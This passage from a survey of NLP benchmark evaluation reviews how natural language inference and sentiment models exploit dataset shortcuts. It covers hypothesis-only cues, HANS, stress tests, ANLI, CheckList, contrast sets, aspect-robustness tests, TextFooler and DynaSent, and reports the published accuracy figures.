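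Labels were mostly harder to predict from the hypothesis alone in datasets whose hypotheses were not written by crowd workers. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only baseline on ten datasets. Its largest absolute gain over the most frequent label was 35 points, on SNLI. It gained nothing on four of the eight datasets without crowd-written hypotheses. But on another of the eight, which a program had generated from older annotations, it reached 86.6%, 21 points above the most frequent label and higher than any published result at the time. That dataset's hypotheses include statements such as "Experts were sentient", which a model can judge from the noun. In another dataset, automatic word replacement had produced bad grammar, which was associated with the label "not entailed".

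Better instructions might prevent the cues, but the evidence is weak. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports lower hypothesis-only scores under several new writing protocols than under the standard one. However, the training sets were small, and the scores may have been lower simply because the new data was of lower quality.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models with access to the premise still use these cues. They split each test set into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it had mislabelled. DIIN, the best of the three full models they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

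Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The split shows some reliance but doesn't measure how much. A model that followed only fastText's cues would get every hard item wrong, and one that guessed at random would get about a third of them right, so DIIN must have used the premise for many of them. Easy items may also be easier because they require simpler inferences, such as recognizing that a dog is an animal. The gap between scores on the hard part of SNLI and the full test set later shrank, from 14 points for DIIN to 8 points for RoBERTa, which scored 84.5% on the hard part and 92.7% on the full set.

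Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels.

### Three heuristics about word order and structure

Some cues depend on both sentences, so a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses with this property are entailed. A model could learn to look for this property without learning what the sentences mean.

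McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether models do this. It targets three rules of thumb, each of which often gives the right answer:

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" | "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't entail "The actor paid the judge" |
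| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge" | "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept" |

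Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each template. They kept the sets from overlapping, so no lexical-overlap item is also a subsequence item. They also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Testers count a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment.

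McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order altogether, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a parse tree of each sentence, and BERT is a pretrained model. In the three middle columns, the first figure is the accuracy on entailed items and the second is the accuracy on non-entailed ones:

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS average |
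|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% | 55% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time, which is right for one half of HANS and wrong for the other. Their average accuracy, in the last column, therefore looks like the result of guessing, although they scored only 1% to 16% on the non-entailment items, which are the ones that matter. Results on HANS mean little unless the tester reports accuracy for each label separately.

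BERT's few successes varied by template. It got 39% of non-entailed items right when the template rearranged a conjunction, as in "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which doesn't entail "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none right when the template swapped the subject and object. It recognized about half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true, but it never recognized that the main clause next to it need not be true.

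People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they err differently from models. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about as accurate on entailed items (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%), so they were not following the heuristics. The crowdworker figures slightly overstate people's accuracy, since McCoy and colleagues discarded more than half of the participants for failing simple control questions.

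Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn the heuristics. In the training set, 2,158 examples support the lexical-overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, while 1,004 support the constituent heuristic and 58 contradict it. Even the examples that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic are weak evidence against it, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, and a model can account for those by learning that such a negation means contradiction.

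The failures seem to come more from the training data than from the models' design. Earlier work had found that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the information to tell who paid whom. When McCoy and colleagues enlarged MNLI by about 8% with 30,000 HANS-like examples, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS and ESIM scored at least 99%. DA still scored 26% on non-entailed lexical-overlap items, as expected for a model that doesn't represent word order.

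A perfect score on familiar templates is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones, however. McCoy and colleagues repeated the training while leaving out some templates and then tested BERT on those. Accuracy rose from 1% to 93% on non-entailed items such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which doesn't entail "The senator saw the actor", even though BERT had not trained on that template. But when the only passive premises in the training data were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently replaced the old heuristic with a new one, that a passive premise never entails an active sentence.

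### Stress tests

HANS starts from a hypothesis about what models might learn. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from mistakes. They read 100 errors that a leading model had made on matched MNLI and sorted them by apparent cause. High or low word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13%, missing world knowledge for 12% and antonyms for 5%. Numbers, long premises and faulty grammar accounted for 3% or 4% each. In 26% of the errors, they saw no cause. They then wrote programs that produce large numbers of items for six of these difficulties:

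- **Antonyms.** The program replaces a noun or adjective with its opposite and pairs the new sentence with the original. The label is always contradiction.
- **Numbers.** The premises come from algebra problems, such as one in which Tim has 350 pounds of cement. The program changes a number or adds "more than" or "less than", so "Tim has less than 750 pounds" is an entailment.
- **Word overlap.** The program adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
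- **Negation.** It adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- **Length.** It adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- **Spelling.** It swaps two letters of one word in the hypothesis or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

The odd phrases work as distractors in NLI because they are tautologies, which add no information that could change the label. If p is the premise, "p and true" is equivalent to p, so it entails and contradicts the same sentences. The same holds for the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues checked that the phrases didn't confuse people. Annotators agreed with the original label on 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of the length items, which is about the usual level for MNLI.

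They tested six models. A year later Nie and colleagues ran the same tests on RoBERTa, once trained on ordinary data and once with their own adversarial data added. Accuracy on the matched versions, in percent, was as follows:

| Test | Six models, 2018 | RoBERTa, 2019 | RoBERTa with adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged MNLI | 63.5 to 74.2 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Antonyms | 6.3 to 36.4 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
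| Numbers | 21.2 to 31.3 | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Word overlap | 47.2 to 58.3 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Negation | 39.5 to 52.4 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Length | 48.0 to 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Spelling | 51.1 to 68.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Pretraining nearly removed the losses from long premises and spelling errors, and it raised antonym scores by at least 45 points. Nie and colleagues tuned their models on development portions of the stress tests, so these gains may be slightly overstated. Scores improved much less on the two tests that add a tautology to the hypothesis. RoBERTa still lost 23 points when the tautology was "and true is true" and 29 points when it was "and false is not true". Nie and colleagues also say that their adversarial data helped particularly on these two tests, but it changed RoBERTa's scores by half a point or less, raising one and lowering the other.

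The low antonym scores of 2018 have the same explanation as the HANS results. Replacing one word in a sentence leaves almost complete overlap with the original, and about 86% of the models' errors on matched items were wrong predictions of entailment, which is why the scores fall below the 33% expected from random guessing. But every item is a contradiction, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. A high score on this test alone is therefore weaker evidence than a high score on both halves of HANS. Some of the successes also seem to come from memorization. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model handled correctly, 89.8% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the pairs that both missed.

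Naik and colleagues found that models predicted "neutral" more often on the negation test, just as they did after "and true is true". If the word "not" had misled the models, they should have predicted "contradiction" more often, but they did not, so the test measured something other than the effect of negation. On the word-overlap test, wrong predictions of "neutral" rose from 33% to 85% of the highest-scoring model's errors. The extra words lower the proportion of the hypothesis that matches the premise, and the models appear to have associated low overlap with unrelated sentences.

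Retraining on the added phrase raised one recurrent network's accuracy on the negation test from 51.4% to 68.9%. When Naik and colleagues changed the phrase to "green is not red", its accuracy fell to 49.0%. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes a way of diagnosing such failures by training a model on a small number of items from the stress test. A few examples closed the gap with ordinary items for word overlap and negation, but brought no significant improvement for spelling or length. For numbers, they closed the gap but lowered the score on ordinary items. The "green is not red" result suggests that, for the tautologies, the models may have learned only to skip one phrase, so closing the gap doesn't show that they already had the ability and lacked only suitable examples.

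### Items written against the current model

Template tests require their writers to guess in advance what a model will get wrong. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues instead had crowdworkers find errors by trying out examples on a model. Each worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis intended to make the model choose the wrong label. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times, or ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked every successful attempt. An item was kept if two of them agreed with the writer's label, with a third worker breaking ties.

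Nie and colleagues ran three rounds in which workers tried to write examples that a model would get wrong. After each round, they trained a stronger model on the examples collected so far. Round 1 used BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, with passages from Wikipedia. Round 2 used several RoBERTa models, with one picked at random for each turn so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. Round 3 added passages from news, fiction, speech transcripts and instructions. The test sets contain only verified examples that the model got wrong.

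One item from round 2 uses a passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The intended label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment, perhaps because most of the hypothesis's words appear in the passage. One checker chose neutral.

The workers had to work harder as the opponents improved. They produced a verified error in 18.3% of their attempts in round 1, but in only 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. The average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. These are the accuracies on the three test sets, where guessing gives 33%:

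| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | All | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | All | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | SNLI, MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

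"All" means SNLI, MNLI, the ANLI training set and a collection of fact-checking claims. BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test set consists of items that this same model had got wrong. RoBERTa, with the same training data, got nearly half of them right. The items in rounds 2 and 3 were selected against RoBERTa in the same way, which may be why XLNet, a pretrained model that had never been the opponent, beat RoBERTa in those rounds despite losing to it in round 1. ANLI scores therefore depend on how closely a model resembles the ones that the writers were trying to fool.

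ANLI also contains hypothesis cues. Cues learned from SNLI and MNLI did not help on it, as the scores near or below chance in the second-to-last row show. But a hypothesis-only model also trained on ANLI scored 42.8% to 49.7%, which is 9 to 16 points above chance. In rounds 2 and 3, the full RoBERTa model scored less than three points higher than this hypothesis-only version. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the test is extremely hard. It also means that most of RoBERTa's gain over chance in those rounds did not require reading the passage.

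Part of the remaining signal may come from the writers' personal styles. Nie and colleagues used some writers only for the test sets, and the three models trained on all the data scored 3 to 5 points lower on those writers' items than on the test sets as a whole. This difference is about a quarter of the margin above chance, though Nie and colleagues call it negligible.

Nie and colleagues tagged 500 development items per round and found that more than half in each round required outside knowledge or additional facts, not just spotting overlap. In rounds 1 and 2, about a third involved numbers, often dates and ages. In round 3, writers used fewer numbers and more inferences about word meanings. This shift is roughly what one would expect if the added training data had made some of the easier ways to fool the models less effective, although the passages had also become more varied.

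### From fine-tuned models to prompted ones

All of these results date from 2018 to 2020 and come from models trained on NLI data. They don't show whether large language models prompted with the task still use the HANS heuristics, or how such models score on ANLI. If the heuristics come mainly from the lopsided examples in MNLI, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, a prompted model that has not been fine-tuned on MNLI should rely on them less, unless its general training data included MNLI or many similar datasets.

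A high HANS score from a prompted model would still need checking, because the templates have been public since 2019 and the model may have seen them in training. After training on similar items, BERT scored perfectly but failed completely on passives it had not seen. Testing the prompted model on new templates for the same three heuristics would show whether it had learned more than the old templates.

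A low score on non-entailed items would also be ambiguous, because a prompted model that tends to answer "yes" to any entailment question would produce the same pattern as one using the overlap heuristic. BERT can't have had this bias, because it reached 84% on MNLI, where about two thirds of the items are not entailed. For a prompted model, the tester should add non-entailed pairs that share few words. If the model rejects those but accepts the non-entailed HANS items, the overlap heuristic is the more likely cause.

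ANLI scores change in meaning more than HANS scores do when later models are tested. ANLI's writers chose items that BERT and RoBERTa failed, and these may not be especially hard for a different kind of model. A large gain over RoBERTa could therefore come from being unlike RoBERTa as well as from better reasoning. Many ANLI passages also describe real people and events, so a prompted model can judge a hypothesis using facts learned in training. Such facts don't help with HANS, whose sentences describe unnamed people such as judges and actors.

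## How is sentiment analysis tested?

A model can label most film reviews correctly without understanding every sentence in them, because reviewers usually express their opinion more than once. An IMDB review averages about 215 words, and a reviewer who disliked the film tends to show it in the adjectives, in comparisons with better films and in the closing rating. In an NLI pair, by contrast, a single word often determines the label.

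A classifier can score well on an unmodified sentiment test set using only word counts. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reports 87.8% accuracy for a support vector machine, a simple classifier, trained on 19,000 IMDB reviews. The classifier received only a weighted count of each word, so it could not distinguish "not good but bad" from "not bad but good". BERT, which takes word order into account, reached 93.2% with the same training data, so its abilities beyond counting words added about five points on this benchmark.

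Some of the words that the linear models weighted most heavily don't express opinions. "Romantic" and "lives" were among the strongest signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" were among the strongest signs of a negative one. Horror films presumably get worse reviews than average in this dataset, but the word "horror" doesn't show that a particular review is negative.

### Short sentences with nothing to spare

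*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a tool modelled on software testing. It tests one ability at a time, using sentences too short to contain extra cues. The tester fills in a grid in which each row is an ability, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and each column is one of three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a collection of simple sentences with known labels. For example, the tester can write a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, then fill each slot from a list to produce many negative sentences like "I didn't love the food". An invariance test applies a label-preserving change to real text, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. A directional expectation test makes a change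 that should move the score in one direction or leave it unchanged. For example, the model fails if adding "You are lame" to a tweet makes the score more positive by over 0.1.

Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text because they compare a model's outputs with each other. A model that gives every text the same score would therefore fail only the minimum functionality tests.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on SST-2. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

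| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation far from the positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
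| Change over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Other people's opinions | "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Person's name swapped | "Sharon" becomes "Erin" | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Place name swapped | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Insult added | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

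Ribeiro and colleagues accepted both "positive" and "neutral" as correct for sentences with a negated negative word, so a service failed only if it labelled a sentence such as "The food is not poor" negative. The two research models did better than the commercial services on most of these tests, although the research models had trained only on film reviews and the vendors list social media as a use for their products.

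Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for their table, and the sentences in each test share a template, so a single weakness can produce a rate of 100%. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a service fails its customers. Models made far fewer errors on negation in real reviews. About 18% of the sentences in the SST-2 validation set contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of them correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. Many of those sentences probably contain other clues to the label, which CheckList's templates remove.

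One group of failures comes from a mismatch between the test and the models. BERT failed 98.4% and RoBERTa 95.4% of the sentences that negate a neutral statement, such as "This aircraft is not private". SST-2 has no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as "neutral". Neither model had been trained to produce such values. The commercial services offer a neutral label, so their failure rates of 40% to 74% on these sentences are more informative.

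CheckList also helped the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service, which already tested its product heavily. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of the ideas went beyond the original grid, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou" and wishes like "I wish it was good", which imply a negative opinion without using a negation.

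### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

CheckList uses artificial sentences, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers edit real IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied. They left out the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to keep it coherent and make only necessary changes. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and picked one accepted version per review at random. This left 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

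Some workers replaced or added modifiers, so that a "fascinating" film became an "expected" one. Others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or recast a fact as a hope by writing that a fictional world "is supposed to be" fantastic. A few used sarcasm, putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?" The accuracy figures combine all of these edits, so they don't show whether sarcasm was harder than the other edits.

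Two workers editing the same review often changed different words. The overlap between their edits is the number of positions both changed divided by the number either changed. It was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks and 16% for the longest reviews. Long reviews offer many places to change the verdict, as one would expect if several passages express the same sentiment.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained five models on one version of the reviews and tested them on both. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on the original reviews and the second is accuracy on the revised ones, in percent:

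| Model | Trained on 1,707 originals | Trained on 1,707 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0 / 51.0 | 58.3 / 91.2 |
| Naive Bayes (also counts words) | 74.9 / 47.3 | 50.9 / 88.7 |
| Bi-LSTM (recurrent network) | 79.3 / 55.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 |
| ELMo (recurrent network with pretrained word representations) | 81.9 / 66.7 | 63.8 / 82.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 |

When the word-counting models were trained on the original reviews and tested on the revised ones, or the reverse, their accuracy fell to chance in one direction and close to it in the other. For example, if "horror" occurs mostly in negative originals, and workers make those reviews positive but keep the word, it occurs mostly in positive revisions. A model that learns the association from one set is then misled by the word in the other. When trained on 19,000 original reviews, naive Bayes improved to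 84.3% on originals but dropped to 42.8% on revisions, which is below chance, so the words that workers kept must often have outweighed the ones they changed.

BERT lost only 5 points on the revisions, whether it trained on 1,707 or 19,000 originals. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining exposed it to text in which the misleading patterns did not hold.

However, the revised reviews also contain shortcuts. Every model scored at least as high when trained and tested on revisions as when trained and tested on originals, and the support vector machine scored 11 points higher. Workers who made a review positive most often inserted words such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing", which would make the revised reviews easier to classify by counting words. BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Part of each loss may therefore come from the crowdworkers'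 style, as in any distribution shift, and not only from the reversed labels.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers edit the same 488 test reviews. They rely on the experts' judgement that an edit is small, rather than on a formula for how close the items of a contrast set must be. In one negative review, the writer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end of the film. In the edited version, the writer was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy".

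The editors did not look at a model's answers while they worked, because Gardner and colleagues wanted to probe the task itself. Editors who watch a model fail tend to target that model's particular quirks, as the writers of ANLI were meant to do. Gardner and colleagues also advise against leaving label-changing edits to a program, since a program that could make them reliably would mostly need to be able to do the task already. Writing and checking the edits took three people about 70 hours for 488 test reviews and 100 validation reviews, or about seven minutes per review.

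BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the versions edited by experts. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample, so the edits had not made the reviews harder for them to judge. BERT's drop of almost 10 points was about twice as large as its drop on the crowdworkers' revisions. This comparison is fairly direct because Gardner and colleagues used the same BERT setup and training data as Kaushik and colleagues. The drop may have been larger because the experts relied less on words like "amazing".

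Gardner and colleagues also report contrast consistency, the share of reviews for which a model labels both the original and its edit correctly. BERT's was 77.8%. If BERT had never mislabeled both versions of a review, its accuracies on the original and edited reviews would imply a figure of 78.0%, so in almost all of its failures it got exactly one version right. Because the two versions have opposite labels, this means BERT gave both the same label for roughly 22% of the reviews.

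Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a model's mistakes but can't rule out others, because no editor can write every nearby variant of an example. The IMDB set includes only one variant per review.

### Praise for the food, blame for the service

Aspect-based tests such as SemEval-2014 test whether a model can identify the opinion on one named target, because a customer may praise the food and criticize the service in the same review. But models rarely need to pay attention to the target in the SemEval test sets. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* that all aspects share the same sentiment in 83.9% of the laptop items and 79.6% of the restaurant items.

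Xing and colleagues trained a version of BERT on the sentence without the target aspect to see how well a model can score while ignoring the target. It scored 80.6% on the restaurant reviews, compared with 83.0% for ordinary BERT. BERT-PT, a version with additional training on reviews, had the best score at 86.7%, but it scored only 63.9% on the 122 restaurant items in which the sentiment toward the target differs from the sentiment toward every other aspect.

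Since 122 items are few, Xing and colleagues wrote a program that makes more by editing each test item in three ways:

- It reverses the opinion on the target. The program looks up an antonym of the opinion word that has the same part of speech, or adds "not" if it finds none, and changes "and" to "but" where needed. The correct label changes.
- It reverses the opinions on the other aspects. For "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor", with "food" as the target, the price becomes unreasonable and the service "extremely poor". The correct label stays "positive".
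- It adds one to three new aspects with the opposite sentiment, using phrases from elsewhere in the dataset, such as "music is too heavy". The correct label stays the same.

Two people checked every new sentence. They accepted 92% as fluent and 94% to 95% as having the intended sentiment, and annotators corrected the rest by hand. Some of the errors came from ambiguous antonyms, as when a laptop's weight was changed from "light" to "dark".

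The following table gives accuracy on the restaurant reviews before and after each edit, in percent. The starting scores differ because not every edit can be applied to every item.

| Model | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opposed aspects added | Original items | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated CNN (convolutional network) | 85.1 → 23.2 | 88.1 → 73.0 | 77.0 → 54.9 | 77.0 | 13.1 |
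| BERT without the aspect | 89.6 → 44.8 | 89.9 → 57.2 | 80.6 → 30.9 | 80.6 | 10.9 |
| BERT | 90.1 → 63.0 | 91.4 → 83.3 | 83.0 → 79.2 | 83.0 | 54.8 |
| BERT-PT | 92.2 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 81.8 | 86.7 → 80.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |
| Average of nine models | 86.9 → 44.8 | 89.0 → 73.3 | 79.8 → 63.5 | 79.8 | 31.6 |

Reversing the sentiment toward the target aspect lowered accuracy the most on average. A model that never changed its answer would lose all its accuracy on this edit, but none when the sentiment toward the other aspects was reversed. The gated CNN comes close to this pattern, so its fairly small loss when the other aspects are reversed doesn't show that it attends to the target. BERT without the aspect as input instead follows the overall tone of the sentence, and its accuracy falls sharply when the added aspects outnumber the target. Telling these faults apart requires comparing results on the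 edit that changes the label with results on the two that preserve it.

The last column is the Aspect Robustness Score, which counts an item as correct only if the model classifies the original and all of its edited versions correctly. BERT-PT fell from 86.7% accuracy to a score of 59.3%, partly because an item can have up to four versions and a single error on any of them makes the whole item wrong. But BERT-PT also lost 19 points on the reversed targets alone, where each item counts once. On the laptop reviews, it fell from 78.5% accuracy to a score of 53.3%.

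Much of this would have shown up without any edits if the test sentences had been chosen better. In MAMS, a later set of restaurant reviews, every sentence has at least two aspects with different sentiments. When Xing and colleagues trained and tested their models on it, BERT scored 84.5% with the aspect and 49.3% without it. The gap was 35 points, compared with 2 on the SemEval restaurant reviews.

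The program can't reverse opinions that depend on knowledge of the world. "A 2-hour wait" is a complaint, but it contains no opinion word to replace. Between 1.4% and 6.6% of the items contain such expressions, so the edited test barely measures how well models understand them.

### Synonyms chosen against the model

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an adversarial search that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. The search needs the model's confidence in each label but not its parameters.

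First, it finds the words that matter most to the model. It deletes one word at a time and scores each word by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If deleting a word changes the model's prediction, it adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's score. It then ranks the words by score, skipping function words such as "the".

Next, it goes down the ranking and, for each word, collects up to 50 close synonyms. It keeps those with the same part of speech and discards any that change the meaning of the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score. If one of the remaining synonyms flips the model's answer, the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. In one negative film review, the characters are in "contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. The search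 changes these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully", and the model then classifies the review as positive.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test items from each of three sentiment datasets. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. Figures are in percent:

| Dataset | Recurrent network | BERT | Words changed to fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
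| MR | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 16.7 |
| IMDB | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Yelp | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 13.9 |

The repeated cues in long reviews give limited protection. Six percent of an average IMDB review is about 13 words, while 17% of an MR sentence is three or four words.

These low scores depend on the search. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random but kept the rest of the procedure, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 68.3% instead of 11.5%. The successful edits also transferred poorly. On edited IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, the recurrent network still scored 85.1%, less than 5 points below its score on the original reviews. TextFooler is therefore more like AddAny, the nonsense-word attack on question answering, than AddSent. It shows that some set of synonyms can make a given model misclassify almost any review, but it doesn't reveal a weakness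 that the models share. The result is also valid only where the new words don't change the correct label, and people gave the original and edited MR sentences the same label in 92% of cases.

### Reviews from other sources

A model trained on film reviews may not work well on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested this too, with models trained on 3,400 original IMDB reviews. BERT scored 90.2% on IMDB, 85.3% on Yelp, 80.0% on Amazon product reviews and 79.3% on tweets. The Bi-LSTM fell much further, from 80.4% on IMDB to 55.3% on tweets. Some of this drop may be because the tweets are harder to classify. To measure how much, one would need the score of a comparable model trained on tweets.

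Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DynaSent*, looked for hard sentences in Yelp reviews, a kind of text their model had been trained on. They trained RoBERTa on five sets of reviews, including Yelp, to label text as positive, negative or neutral, and then ran it on sentences from eight million Yelp reviews. Half of the sentences they collected were ones the model had labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Because a negative review can contain a positive sentence, five crowdworkers labelled each sentence, and a label needed three votes.

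The sentences the model got wrong are often ordinary. It labeled "The price was okay, not too pricey" neutral and "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" negative, while most workers labeled both positive. Potts and colleagues assembled the first-round test set so that the model would score exactly at chance, 33.3 F1 on every label, so this score, like BERT's zero on ANLI, only reflects how the examples were selected.

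In the second round, crowdworkers wrote new sentences, or edited existing ones, to fool a second model that had also been trained on the first-round sentences. The original RoBERTa model's F1 on these sentences, averaged over the three labels, was only 56.8, compared with 72.2 to 79.7 on ordinary test sets. This result is more useful than the first round's because the sentences were not written to fool the original model.

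Even on ordinary test sets, the model did worst on neutral items, with an F1 of 44 to 59, compared with 84 to 91 for positive and negative items. Potts and colleagues blame the labels as much as the model. Benchmarks usually take neutral examples from reviews with middling ratings, which include reviews by writers with no opinion and by writers with mixed opinions. DynaSent's annotators could choose "mixed sentiment" separately from neutral. Three of five chose it for "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses", which the model had labelled negative, and the other two chose negative. When a model's answer to a sentence like this differs from the benchmark label, that is weak evidence that the model misread the sentence.

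### Prompted models

These results are all from 2019 and 2020 and cover fine-tuned models or the commercial services of the time. To test a prompted model, the tester must first decide which answers to allow. "Mixed" may be an accurate answer for a review that contains both praise and criticism, but IMDB has no such label. As with HANS, a recent model may also have been trained on CheckList's templates and the edited IMDB reviews.

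*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on six tasks, including sentiment analysis. GPT-4o made small changes to existing test items, each aimed at one feature of language, such as spelling, word order, negation, dialect or an added opinion word. For the sentiment items, human annotators then checked that the edited text was fluent and labelled it again without seeing the old label. This produced about 1,700 edited items for each classification task. The paper tested three fine-tuned models, including BERT, three general prompted models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5) and two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1).

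Otmakhova and colleagues measure the percentage of items on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after an edit, rather than the drop in accuracy. If a model gets 10 of 100 items newly wrong and 8 others newly right, its accuracy falls by only 2 points, but it scores 18 on this measure. Like worst-case accuracy, the measure also works for label-changing edits.

Across the six tasks, the prompted models were more robust than the fine-tuned ones but still unstable under many of the edits. Negation did more harm than corruptions such as swapped letters, which fits CheckList's results from 2019. Larger models were more robust only to surface changes such as spelling, and on some tasks the reasoning models were less robust than the general ones. The effect of each edit varied greatly between tasks, so these findings may not hold for sentiment analysis. They also provide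 little evidence about mixed reviews, because Otmakhova and colleagues discarded any edited sentiment item that annotators labelled neutral.

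## How is relation extraction tested?

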